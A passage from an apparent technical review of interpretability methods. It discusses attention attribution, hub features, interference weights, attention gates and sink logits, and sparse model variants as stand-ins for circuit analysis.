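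Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to explain why a head attends where it does. An attention score before softmax depends linearly on the residual stream at each of the two positions. If a sparse autoencoder writes the stream at position $i$ as a sum of feature directions $v_a$ with activations $z_a^{(i)}$, plus a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$, then, leaving out the fixed scale factors, the score is

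$$s_{ij} = \Big(\sum_a z_a^{(i)}v_a + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_c z_c^{(j)}v_c + b + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms for the biases and errors. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 of these pair terms, so the analyst sorts them by size.

The analyst also needs to know which heads carry an edge, but the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head. They then split each edge into contributions from individual heads, called head loadings. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear.

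The method revealed a mechanism that was absent from the frozen graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that determine the answer receive strong input from similar features on the word "banana". The cases differ in their attention heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in only these heads' queries switched the answer from "Yes" to "No".

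Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains scores but not the competition between positions. That is a serious gap for sinks, because a head can stop attending to a word simply because the sink's score has risen. However, softmax depends only on differences between scores. For a sink at position 0,

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i0}} = s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

An analyst can therefore subtract one list of terms from the other to see which features move attention from the sink to token $j$. In models with rotary position encoding, the query and key matrices depend on the distance between tokens, so each score needs its own version of these matrices.

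Head loadings are proportional to attention, so a head that attends mostly to the sink has small loadings and may never be inspected. The analyst should therefore also check heads that are inactive on this prompt but active on a similar one. The features at the sink may be PC1 tiles, which are safer to treat as one component in the key.

### Hubs in single-cell models

The most complete maps of feature connections come from models of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer contains 1,393,850 connections from features at layer 5 to features at layers 6, 11 and 17. The median layer 5 feature has 284 connections, and the largest hub has 2,138.

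The 72 features with more than 1,000 connections have only about 6% to 7% of all connections, based on the published counts for the top 20 and the limits those counts place on the rest. Kendiukhov compares the distribution to scale-free networks, where a few nodes can have a very large share of the connections, but connections here are spread much more evenly. The three later layers have 13,824 features in total, so the median feature affects about 2% of them and the largest hub about 15%.

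Hubs were also about as hard to interpret as other features. Eight of the top 20 (40%) had no known biological function, compared with 46% of all features. An analyst who traces only features with known functions will still miss many hubs, as well as many ordinary features.

The number of connections counted per feature depends on the protocol. Kendiukhov compares the average of 343 connections per feature with 1,737 in an earlier map of 30 selected features. The larger figure seems to be a mistake, since it comes from dividing 52,116 connections by 30. The earlier paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reports that those connections belong to 120 features at four layers, and gives an average of 1,389 for layer 5. Most of the remaining difference comes from the number of later layers measured.

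| Layer 5 of Geneformer | Selective map | Exhaustive map |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Average connections per feature | 1,389 | 343 |
| Average per later layer | 116 | 114 |
| Connections to layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Connections to layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

Per layer, the two maps almost agree. A total without the number of possible targets is therefore hard to interpret.

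Even after this correction, the count depends on the data used to train the sparse autoencoders and the data used as input. Autoencoders trained on several tissues gave 18% to 21% more connections between most pairs of layers. With those autoencoders, layer 0 features averaged 236 connections to layer 5 on the cancer cell line used in the main experiments, but only 75 on cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. A feature could be a hub on one dataset but not on another.

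Both maps count effects by any route, and a small effect can pass their threshold of half a standard deviation if it is consistent. For example, a feature that lengthens the residual vector could appear to be a hub by slightly shrinking thousands of later activations in every cell.

Connections also overlap, so adding up the connections of several hubs would overstate their joint importance. When Kendiukhov removed three features related to the same biological process, the combined effect was 59% of the sum of their separate effects.

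### The evidence from language models

No one seems to have counted feature connections in a language model at a comparable scale. The closest evidence comes from motif analysis, a technique from systems biology that counts small wiring patterns in a graph and compares the counts with those in randomised graphs. An exploratory analysis of 99 public attribution graphs found more feedforward loops than expected by chance in every graph. In a feedforward loop, one feature affects another both directly and through a third.

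The randomised graphs kept every node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, so each had the same hubs as the original. The result therefore describes how nodes are connected once their degrees are fixed, and doesn't show whether the graphs have unusual hubs.

The graphs can be dense even after pruning. One graph, for a request that the model refused, had 69 nodes and 876 edges. If all edges point forwards, 69 nodes can have at most 2,346 of them, so over a third of the possible edges were present. Most features in such a graph have many connections, which makes true hubs harder to distinguish.

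### Why raw weights exaggerate connectivity

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find hubs across all prompts, an analyst might count each feature's large virtual weights instead. But a model has far more features than dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a feature can connect to 10 million later features. If their directions were random, a typical virtual weight would be about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in magnitude. About 14,000 weights would exceed 0.05 in magnitude by chance. These accidental connections are called interference weights.

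In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to copy 100 features through a layer of 20 dimensions. The task needs only 100 connections, one from each feature to itself, but the virtual weights form a full $100 \times 100$ matrix. They then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

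Ameisen and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their 18-layer language model. They sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens to see whether connected features were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights (beyond the 99.9999th percentile), a substantial share connected features that were never active together. Some of these weights might matter on rarer text, but many are probably interference.

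Massive activations add a separate distortion, because the formula for a virtual weight leaves out normalisation. In the same 4,096-dimensional stream, a feature that writes a value of 2,600 contributes about 41 to a typical unrelated feature before normalisation. An ordinary feature that writes a value of 5 contributes 0.08, about 520 times less. Normalisation divides the first contribution by about 41, at the token with the massive activation, and the second by 0.2, at an ordinary token. The contributions become 1.0 and 0.4, so the first feature is only 2.6 times as influential as the second.

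### Weighting connections by co-activation

One way to remove interference is to multiply each virtual weight by how strongly the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues propose target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the source, $a_j$ that of the target and $V_{ij}$ the virtual weight. If the features are never active together, the result is zero, however large $V_{ij}$ is. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list.

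Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic tested whether these connections help predict a feature's effect. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.45 when given the texts and output tokens associated with each feature, and 0.36 when also given the downstream connections. The improvement is modest, and 10 groups is a small sample.

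TWERA has two weaknesses for studying hubs. It misses inhibition, because a feature that suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it. It also overweights dense features. If two features are active independently, the multiplier is the source's average activation. A source with an activation of 5 on half of all tokens has a multiplier of 2.5, while one with the same activation on 0.1% of tokens has a multiplier of 0.005. Dense features therefore seem well connected even if they have no special relationship to their targets. Comparing $\mathbb{E}[a_ia_j]$ with $\mathbb{E}[a_i]\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ shows how much of the co-activation is due to frequency alone.

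### All the weights of a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues measured interference directly in a small language model with one layer, no normalisation and 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder with 4,096 features to rewrite the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

They scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to output token $j$, it is

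$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that token. A large weight is ineffective if its source is rarely active or its target is never plausible at the time. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

where $t$ is the correct next token and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is that token and 0 otherwise.

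The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term in the helpfulness formula is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so this weight can only do harm. But it is only about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from the same token, because other paths strongly suppress "utions". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", to second place.

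Large weights can also cancel each other out. For a feature that detects line breaks in code, the largest positive direct inputs came from token positions. A second set of position inputs, which arrived through attention, almost exactly offset them, so the total was nearly constant. An analyst who counted these weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends on position.

The pruning results give some support to the idea that circuits are sparse. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. From a random sample, Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of all weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness.

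Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count. About 48% of the sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness, which corresponds to roughly 158 million in the full model. When Turner and colleagues pruned the model to 1% of its virtual weights, about the number of its original parameters, performance dropped considerably.

This is strong evidence against a small global circuit diagram built from these features, but weaker evidence against sparse circuits in general. The 2.9 million parameters determine all 331 million virtual weights, so the helpful weights can't all represent independent facts. A different set of features might need fewer connections. A single prompt also uses only the weights of its active features, so its circuit can be small even if the global graph is dense. The study provides little evidence about massive activations, because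 a one-layer model without normalisation lacks the mechanism that makes them important to later layers.

### Transcoders trained with few connections

Another approach is to train for sparse connections. Turner and colleagues describe transcoders that mask the virtual weights between features during training. The mask sets most weights to exactly zero, and a penalty limits how many remain. Each feature then depends on the same list of earlier features for every prompt, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold.

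The evidence for this method is preliminary. In an experiment on the six-layer model Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of allowed connections increased. In the version examined most closely, the median feature had about 100 connections, which is still too many to read easily. Many features died, but this also happened in ordinary transcoders trained the same way, so the masks were probably not the main cause.

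Feature splitting can also inflate the number of connections. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection to each.

The method can leave hubs in place because it penalises the total number of connections, so one feature can have thousands of outgoing connections if the others have few. The sparse transcoder in this experiment also used the original model's attention weights and normalisation scales, so it can't show how features change attention to a sink.

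### How to read a graph that may contain hubs

The analyst should first build graphs for several prompts, including some with the same opening but a different task. A feature that is equally active in all of them is background for that comparison, even if it has more edges than any other. Ameisen and colleagues suggest leaving out features that appear across a family of prompts. It is better to match groups of related features than individual ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them.

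Degree is more informative as a share of the possible targets, at three or four pruning thresholds. A feature that is a hub at only one threshold is weak evidence. A useful addition is the effective number of connections,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_t |w_t|\big)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of the edge to target $t$. It equals 100 for a feature with 100 equal edges, but only about 4 for a feature with one edge of weight 1 and 99 of weight 0.01. For connections that hold across prompts, the analyst can rank by TWERA and list each feature's firing frequency beside it, so that dense features don't pass for specific ones.

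Finally, the analyst should replace the suspected hub's activation with its value from another prompt, first with attention and normalisation frozen and then with them unfrozen separately. With both frozen, the result should match the graph. If unfreezing attention changes the effect, the feature also affects where heads attend, and its contributions to the attention scores of the sink and the competing tokens should show how. If unfreezing only the normalisation changes the effect, the feature acts by rescaling other features, and the graph's edges will understate its reach at any threshold.

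## Using models altered to have fewer hubs

The corrections described so far change the analyst's tools, but researchers can also change the model so that it has fewer hubs. Some developers build such a change into the models they release, and analysts then study the released model directly. In other cases, researchers alter a copy of an existing model to make it easier to analyze. A circuit found in the copy is evidence about the original only if both models reach the answer in the same way.

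### Gates on attention outputs

A gate lets a head switch off without a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $y_i$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the current token's normalised residual vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They tried several versions in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the largest activation is the average of each layer's maximum.

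| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| One per coordinate, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Fixed, whatever the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

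The pattern supports the view that most sinks serve to turn heads off. The sink almost disappears only when the current token can turn off one head and leave the others active. A shared gate can't turn off just one head, a fixed gate can't respond to the text, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 can't turn any head off.

The gate on value vectors lowered the largest activation by 88% but left a substantial sink. This gate depends on the token that receives the attention, so the current token can't use it to turn a head off. Chen and Yao's rescaled value vectors also reduced activations but left sinks as strong as before. The result adds to earlier evidence that sinks don't require massive activations, although a few layers could have values much larger than the average of 125. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) has a clearer case, in which changing the attention mask produced more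 sinks than the baseline but much shorter residual vectors.

Gating also improved performance. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.8% to 60.8% with a gate per coordinate, and running time increased by less than 2%. The extra layer does use more memory during training. By contrast, Shi and colleagues found that removing sinks completely always hurt performance, while weakening them moderately helped. The difference may be that a gate replaces the off switch as well as removing the sink. Very small models may not show the benefit, since gating did not reproduce the published drop in attention to the first token in the million-parameter models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

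No one seems to have measured whether gated models have smaller circuits, but it should be easier to explain why a head is off. A gate's input is a weighted sum of only the current token's features, so 100 active features give 100 terms, whereas an attention score would have 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. A single gate per head is the easiest to interpret and removes nearly as much of the attention sink as a gate per coordinate.

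Attribution patching can still miss effects because a sigmoid saturates just as softmax does. If a patch raises a gate's input from −5 to 2, the gate goes from 0.7% to 88% open, but the gradient at −5 predicts a rise of only 4.7 points. The analyst can fix this by recomputing the gate exactly and using gradients only for the computation after it.

Results also depend on whether the analyst measures a head before or after its gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examined a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. Before the gate, the strongest pattern across tokens often still followed the attention paid to sinks. The gate then removed about 95% of the output's energy (its squared size) in the directions tested. An analyst who measured only the output before the gate would therefore see sink effects that barely reach the residual stream. Gated models still need a test for broadcast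 sinks, because these became more common in Fesser and colleagues' gated vision models.

### Learned sink logits

The learned sink logit in gpt-oss looks like a different solution, but it is also a gate. If $b$ is the logit and $A_{ij}$ the ordinary softmax weight, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the model's attention weight is

$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\sigma(\ell_i - b), \qquad \ell_i = \log\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}$$

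This follows from multiplying and dividing the modified softmax by the ordinary denominator. The gate is a single number for the whole head and opens when the scores are high relative to $b$.

The gate opens for a high score on any token, including the first. Suppose $b = 5$ and ten ordinary tokens have scores of zero. The gate is then 6% open. If the first token has a score of 6, the gate is 74% open, but the first token takes 72% of the attention and the ten ordinary tokens share less than 2%. The head is nearly off in both cases, so training puts no strong pressure on the model to remove the first-token sink once it has formed.

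This could explain why the first-token sink survived in several heads when *MiniMax Sparse Attention* tested a learned logit. The final model omits the logit, partly because the sink survived and partly because the logit added parameters and complexity.

A learned logit also can't replace a broadcast sink, because it has no value vector and so adds nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that gpt-oss still uses massive activations at the first token to supply the constant updates that a broadcast sink provides. This is a hypothesis, though it would fit the very large activations in gpt-oss-20b. The first-token sink in gpt-oss is still sensitive to the residual stream. When Yang and Song made two opposite edits to the stream after layer 10, the sink's strength at later full-attention layers differed between the two edits in all 30 test prompts.

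The main advantage for patching is that the logit is a fixed parameter, so it is the same in every prompt and an analyst can't remove it by accident when ablating the first token. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), it also stays available in sliding-window layers, so heads there can still switch off after the first token has left the window.

Saturation is as severe as before. Replacing the sink in the earlier two-token example with a learned logit of 6 changes neither the true effect nor the gradient's underestimate of it. Recomputing the softmax corrects the underestimate only if the analyst's code includes $b$ in the denominator.

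### Register tokens

According to Qiu and colleagues, Darcet and colleagues found in 2023 that vision transformers use some redundant image tokens to hold excess attention. Extra tokens called registers can take over this role from the image patches.

The patches lose their dominant principal component whether a developer trains the model with registers or adds one afterwards. But the sinks mostly move to the registers, so the model still has hubs.

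A register resembles the start token of a language model, but its activations can differ between inputs, which matters for patching. The start token's activations are the same in every prompt, while a register attends to the whole image and may carry information about it. The analyst therefore can't treat a register as background without first swapping its value vectors between images.

### Which current models have gates or sink logits

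Several recent open models have a gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that Qwen3-Next adopted the gate of Qiu and colleagues. Massive activations should cause few problems in Qwen3-Next, but an analyst training a sparse autoencoder on it should still check for a constant offset.

Kimi K3 has gates in its 24 global attention layers, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* Its other 69 layers use linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. The developers' report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks, so an analyst would have to measure them first.

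*Motif 3* (2026) describes a gate on each coordinate of the attention output, combined with a second mechanism that can also silence a head. Each "signal" head subtracts the output of a "noise" head, scaled by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Both heads read the same values, so the net weight on token $j$ is

$$A^{\text{signal}}_{ij} - \lambda_i A^{\text{noise}}_{ij}$$

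If both heads give the first token 80% of their attention and $\lambda = 0.9$, the net weight on that token is 8%. The usual sink score would count two sinks even though they almost cancel. The model also has several parallel residual streams, so the test for massive activations has to cover each of them.

The gpt-oss models have learned sink logits but still have first-token sinks and massive activations, so nearly all the earlier warnings apply to them. These warnings also apply to GPT-2, Pythia and the Llama models, which have neither design and are used in much of circuit research. The name of a new model's attention mechanism is therefore a poor guide to whether the warnings apply, and the measurements at the start of an analysis are still necessary.

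### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, altered existing models so that most attention weights are exactly zero. They gave each pair of positions a switch $G_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

Training minimises the expected number of open switches while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The penalty on open switches grows when the loss is below the target and shrinks when it is above.

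GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, or about five of the 2,080 possible per head in a text of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48 in the original, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Each model took one or two weeks on a single GPU.

The sinks largely disappeared too. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token was mostly confined to the first three layers and was about zero from layer 5 onwards. This makes sense because an edge to a sink is penalized as much as any other edge, and a head can now write nothing by closing all its switches.

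A hidden sink could still remain, because the switches act after softmax and the formula doesn't rescale the remaining weights. If the first token has 90% of the softmax weight and its switch is off, a content token whose switch is on can have at most 10%. The first token would then still limit how much the head writes, without any visible edge. Analysts should therefore check the softmax weights both before and after the switches are applied.

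When GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90% of its preference for the correct letter, but only 9 in the sparse version. Across all tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

Attribution graphs also became easier to explain. In the altered model's graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. An analyst with fewer heads to inspect is less likely to overlook an important one.

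### Training with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so most neurons have only a few connections.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept performance high with every other node fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with the same pretraining loss.

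The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer writes one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later head uses the first signal to find the mark, then copies the second. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges, including those the task doesn't use, so it might be possible to trace them without a specific task in mind.

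Another circuit depends on an attention sink. To detect whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a later head compares the result with a strong sink. When the signal is strong, the head attends to the brackets and promotes a double closing bracket. Otherwise it attends to the sink and writes little. The model includes learned sink logits, which Gao and colleagues found gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss. The sink is clearly part of this circuit, so reducing the number of connections doesn't make sinks unnecessary.

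The training method limits the number of nonzero weights in a whole matrix, so a single neuron could still have many connections. It's also unclear whether weight sparsity reduces massive activations. Gao and colleagues found that it raises the kurtosis of the residual stream and interpreted this as a sign of sparser activations. But kurtosis also rises when a few values become extreme, so the increase alone doesn't show which occurred.

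The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights badly. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the best models. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the extra computation "a terrible cost", but defends the approach because it guarantees there are no interference weights.

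Small circuits can also misrepresent the sparse model itself. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the reduction in size on two of three tasks and found it weaker on the third. It then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

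In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of cases where two names had the same gender, but many pruned circuits almost always chose the wrong one. Pruning had used only examples with names of different genders, and the resulting circuits often relied on a shortcut that worked on those examples.

Normalisation contributed to the problem. Pruning shortens the final residual vector, so the last normalisation magnifies what the few remaining nodes write to it. Fixing the normalisation scale at its original values made the circuits much larger. These experiments replaced removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be safer. The post attributes the problem to the pruning and doesn't conclude that weight-sparse training is a mistake.

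### Whether a copy is a fair stand-in

Similar predictions are weak evidence that a copy works like the original. For example, entropy neurons have almost no effect in Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, so a study of confidence in those models would miss the neurons' role in the original. The per-token losses of weight-sparse and dense models are as strongly correlated as those of two dense models with different seeds, but this is also weak evidence that the sparse and dense models work alike.

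Draye and colleagues compared the mechanisms of the sparse GPT-2 with those of the original. On two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse model were also among the most important in the original. This is probably well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would share about 14%. But the individual attention edges overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. So the sparse model uses many of the same heads but mostly moves information between different positions than the original does. Draye and colleagues say they did not aim to preserve the original circuit and expect sparsity to reorganise the computation. Their nine-head copying circuit therefore describes the sparse model well but is only a hypothesis about GPT-2.

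The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse model averages over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute its signal for nesting. Gao and colleagues found that the sparse model did fail on long lists, and that dense models of similar ability failed on them too. This suggests that the sparse and dense models share a weakness, although a dense model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

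Their strongest test used bridges, learned maps between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one at every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model so that a forward pass could switch from either model to the other partway through and still predict well. They then changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Changing a node that represents the type of quotation mark sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a node that represents whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. This is causal evidence that the two models represent some of the same information, but it covers only two hand-picked nodes and a four-layer dense model. It also doesn't show that the dense model computes that information in the same way as the sparse one.

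A copy whose weights stay closer to the original's might be easier to justify as a stand-in for it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces each weight matrix $W$ of an existing model with a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. The analyst can then measure the error of each replacement separately, which is impossible when the whole model has been retrained. Small errors may still add up, so the replacements also need to be tested together. The paper runs this test on GPT-2 Small, with all 48 attention and MLP matrices replaced at once.

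*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with 416 million parameters at five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90% zero weights. Intermediate levels like these could show whether a circuit changes gradually as more weights are zero or is replaced by another one.

The most useful check on a circuit found in a sparse model is to test it in the original model. Sparse post-training keeps the layout of heads, so an analyst could take the nine copying heads from the sparse GPT-2 and patch the same nine in the original. If they recover much more of the behaviour than nine random heads, and nearly as much as the original's own top nine, they are a real part of the original circuit. Otherwise, the result applies only to the sparse model.

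This check can't recover anything the alteration removed, so the hubs themselves have to be studied in the original model. For example, a copy without a first-token sink can't show how the original's heads switch off.
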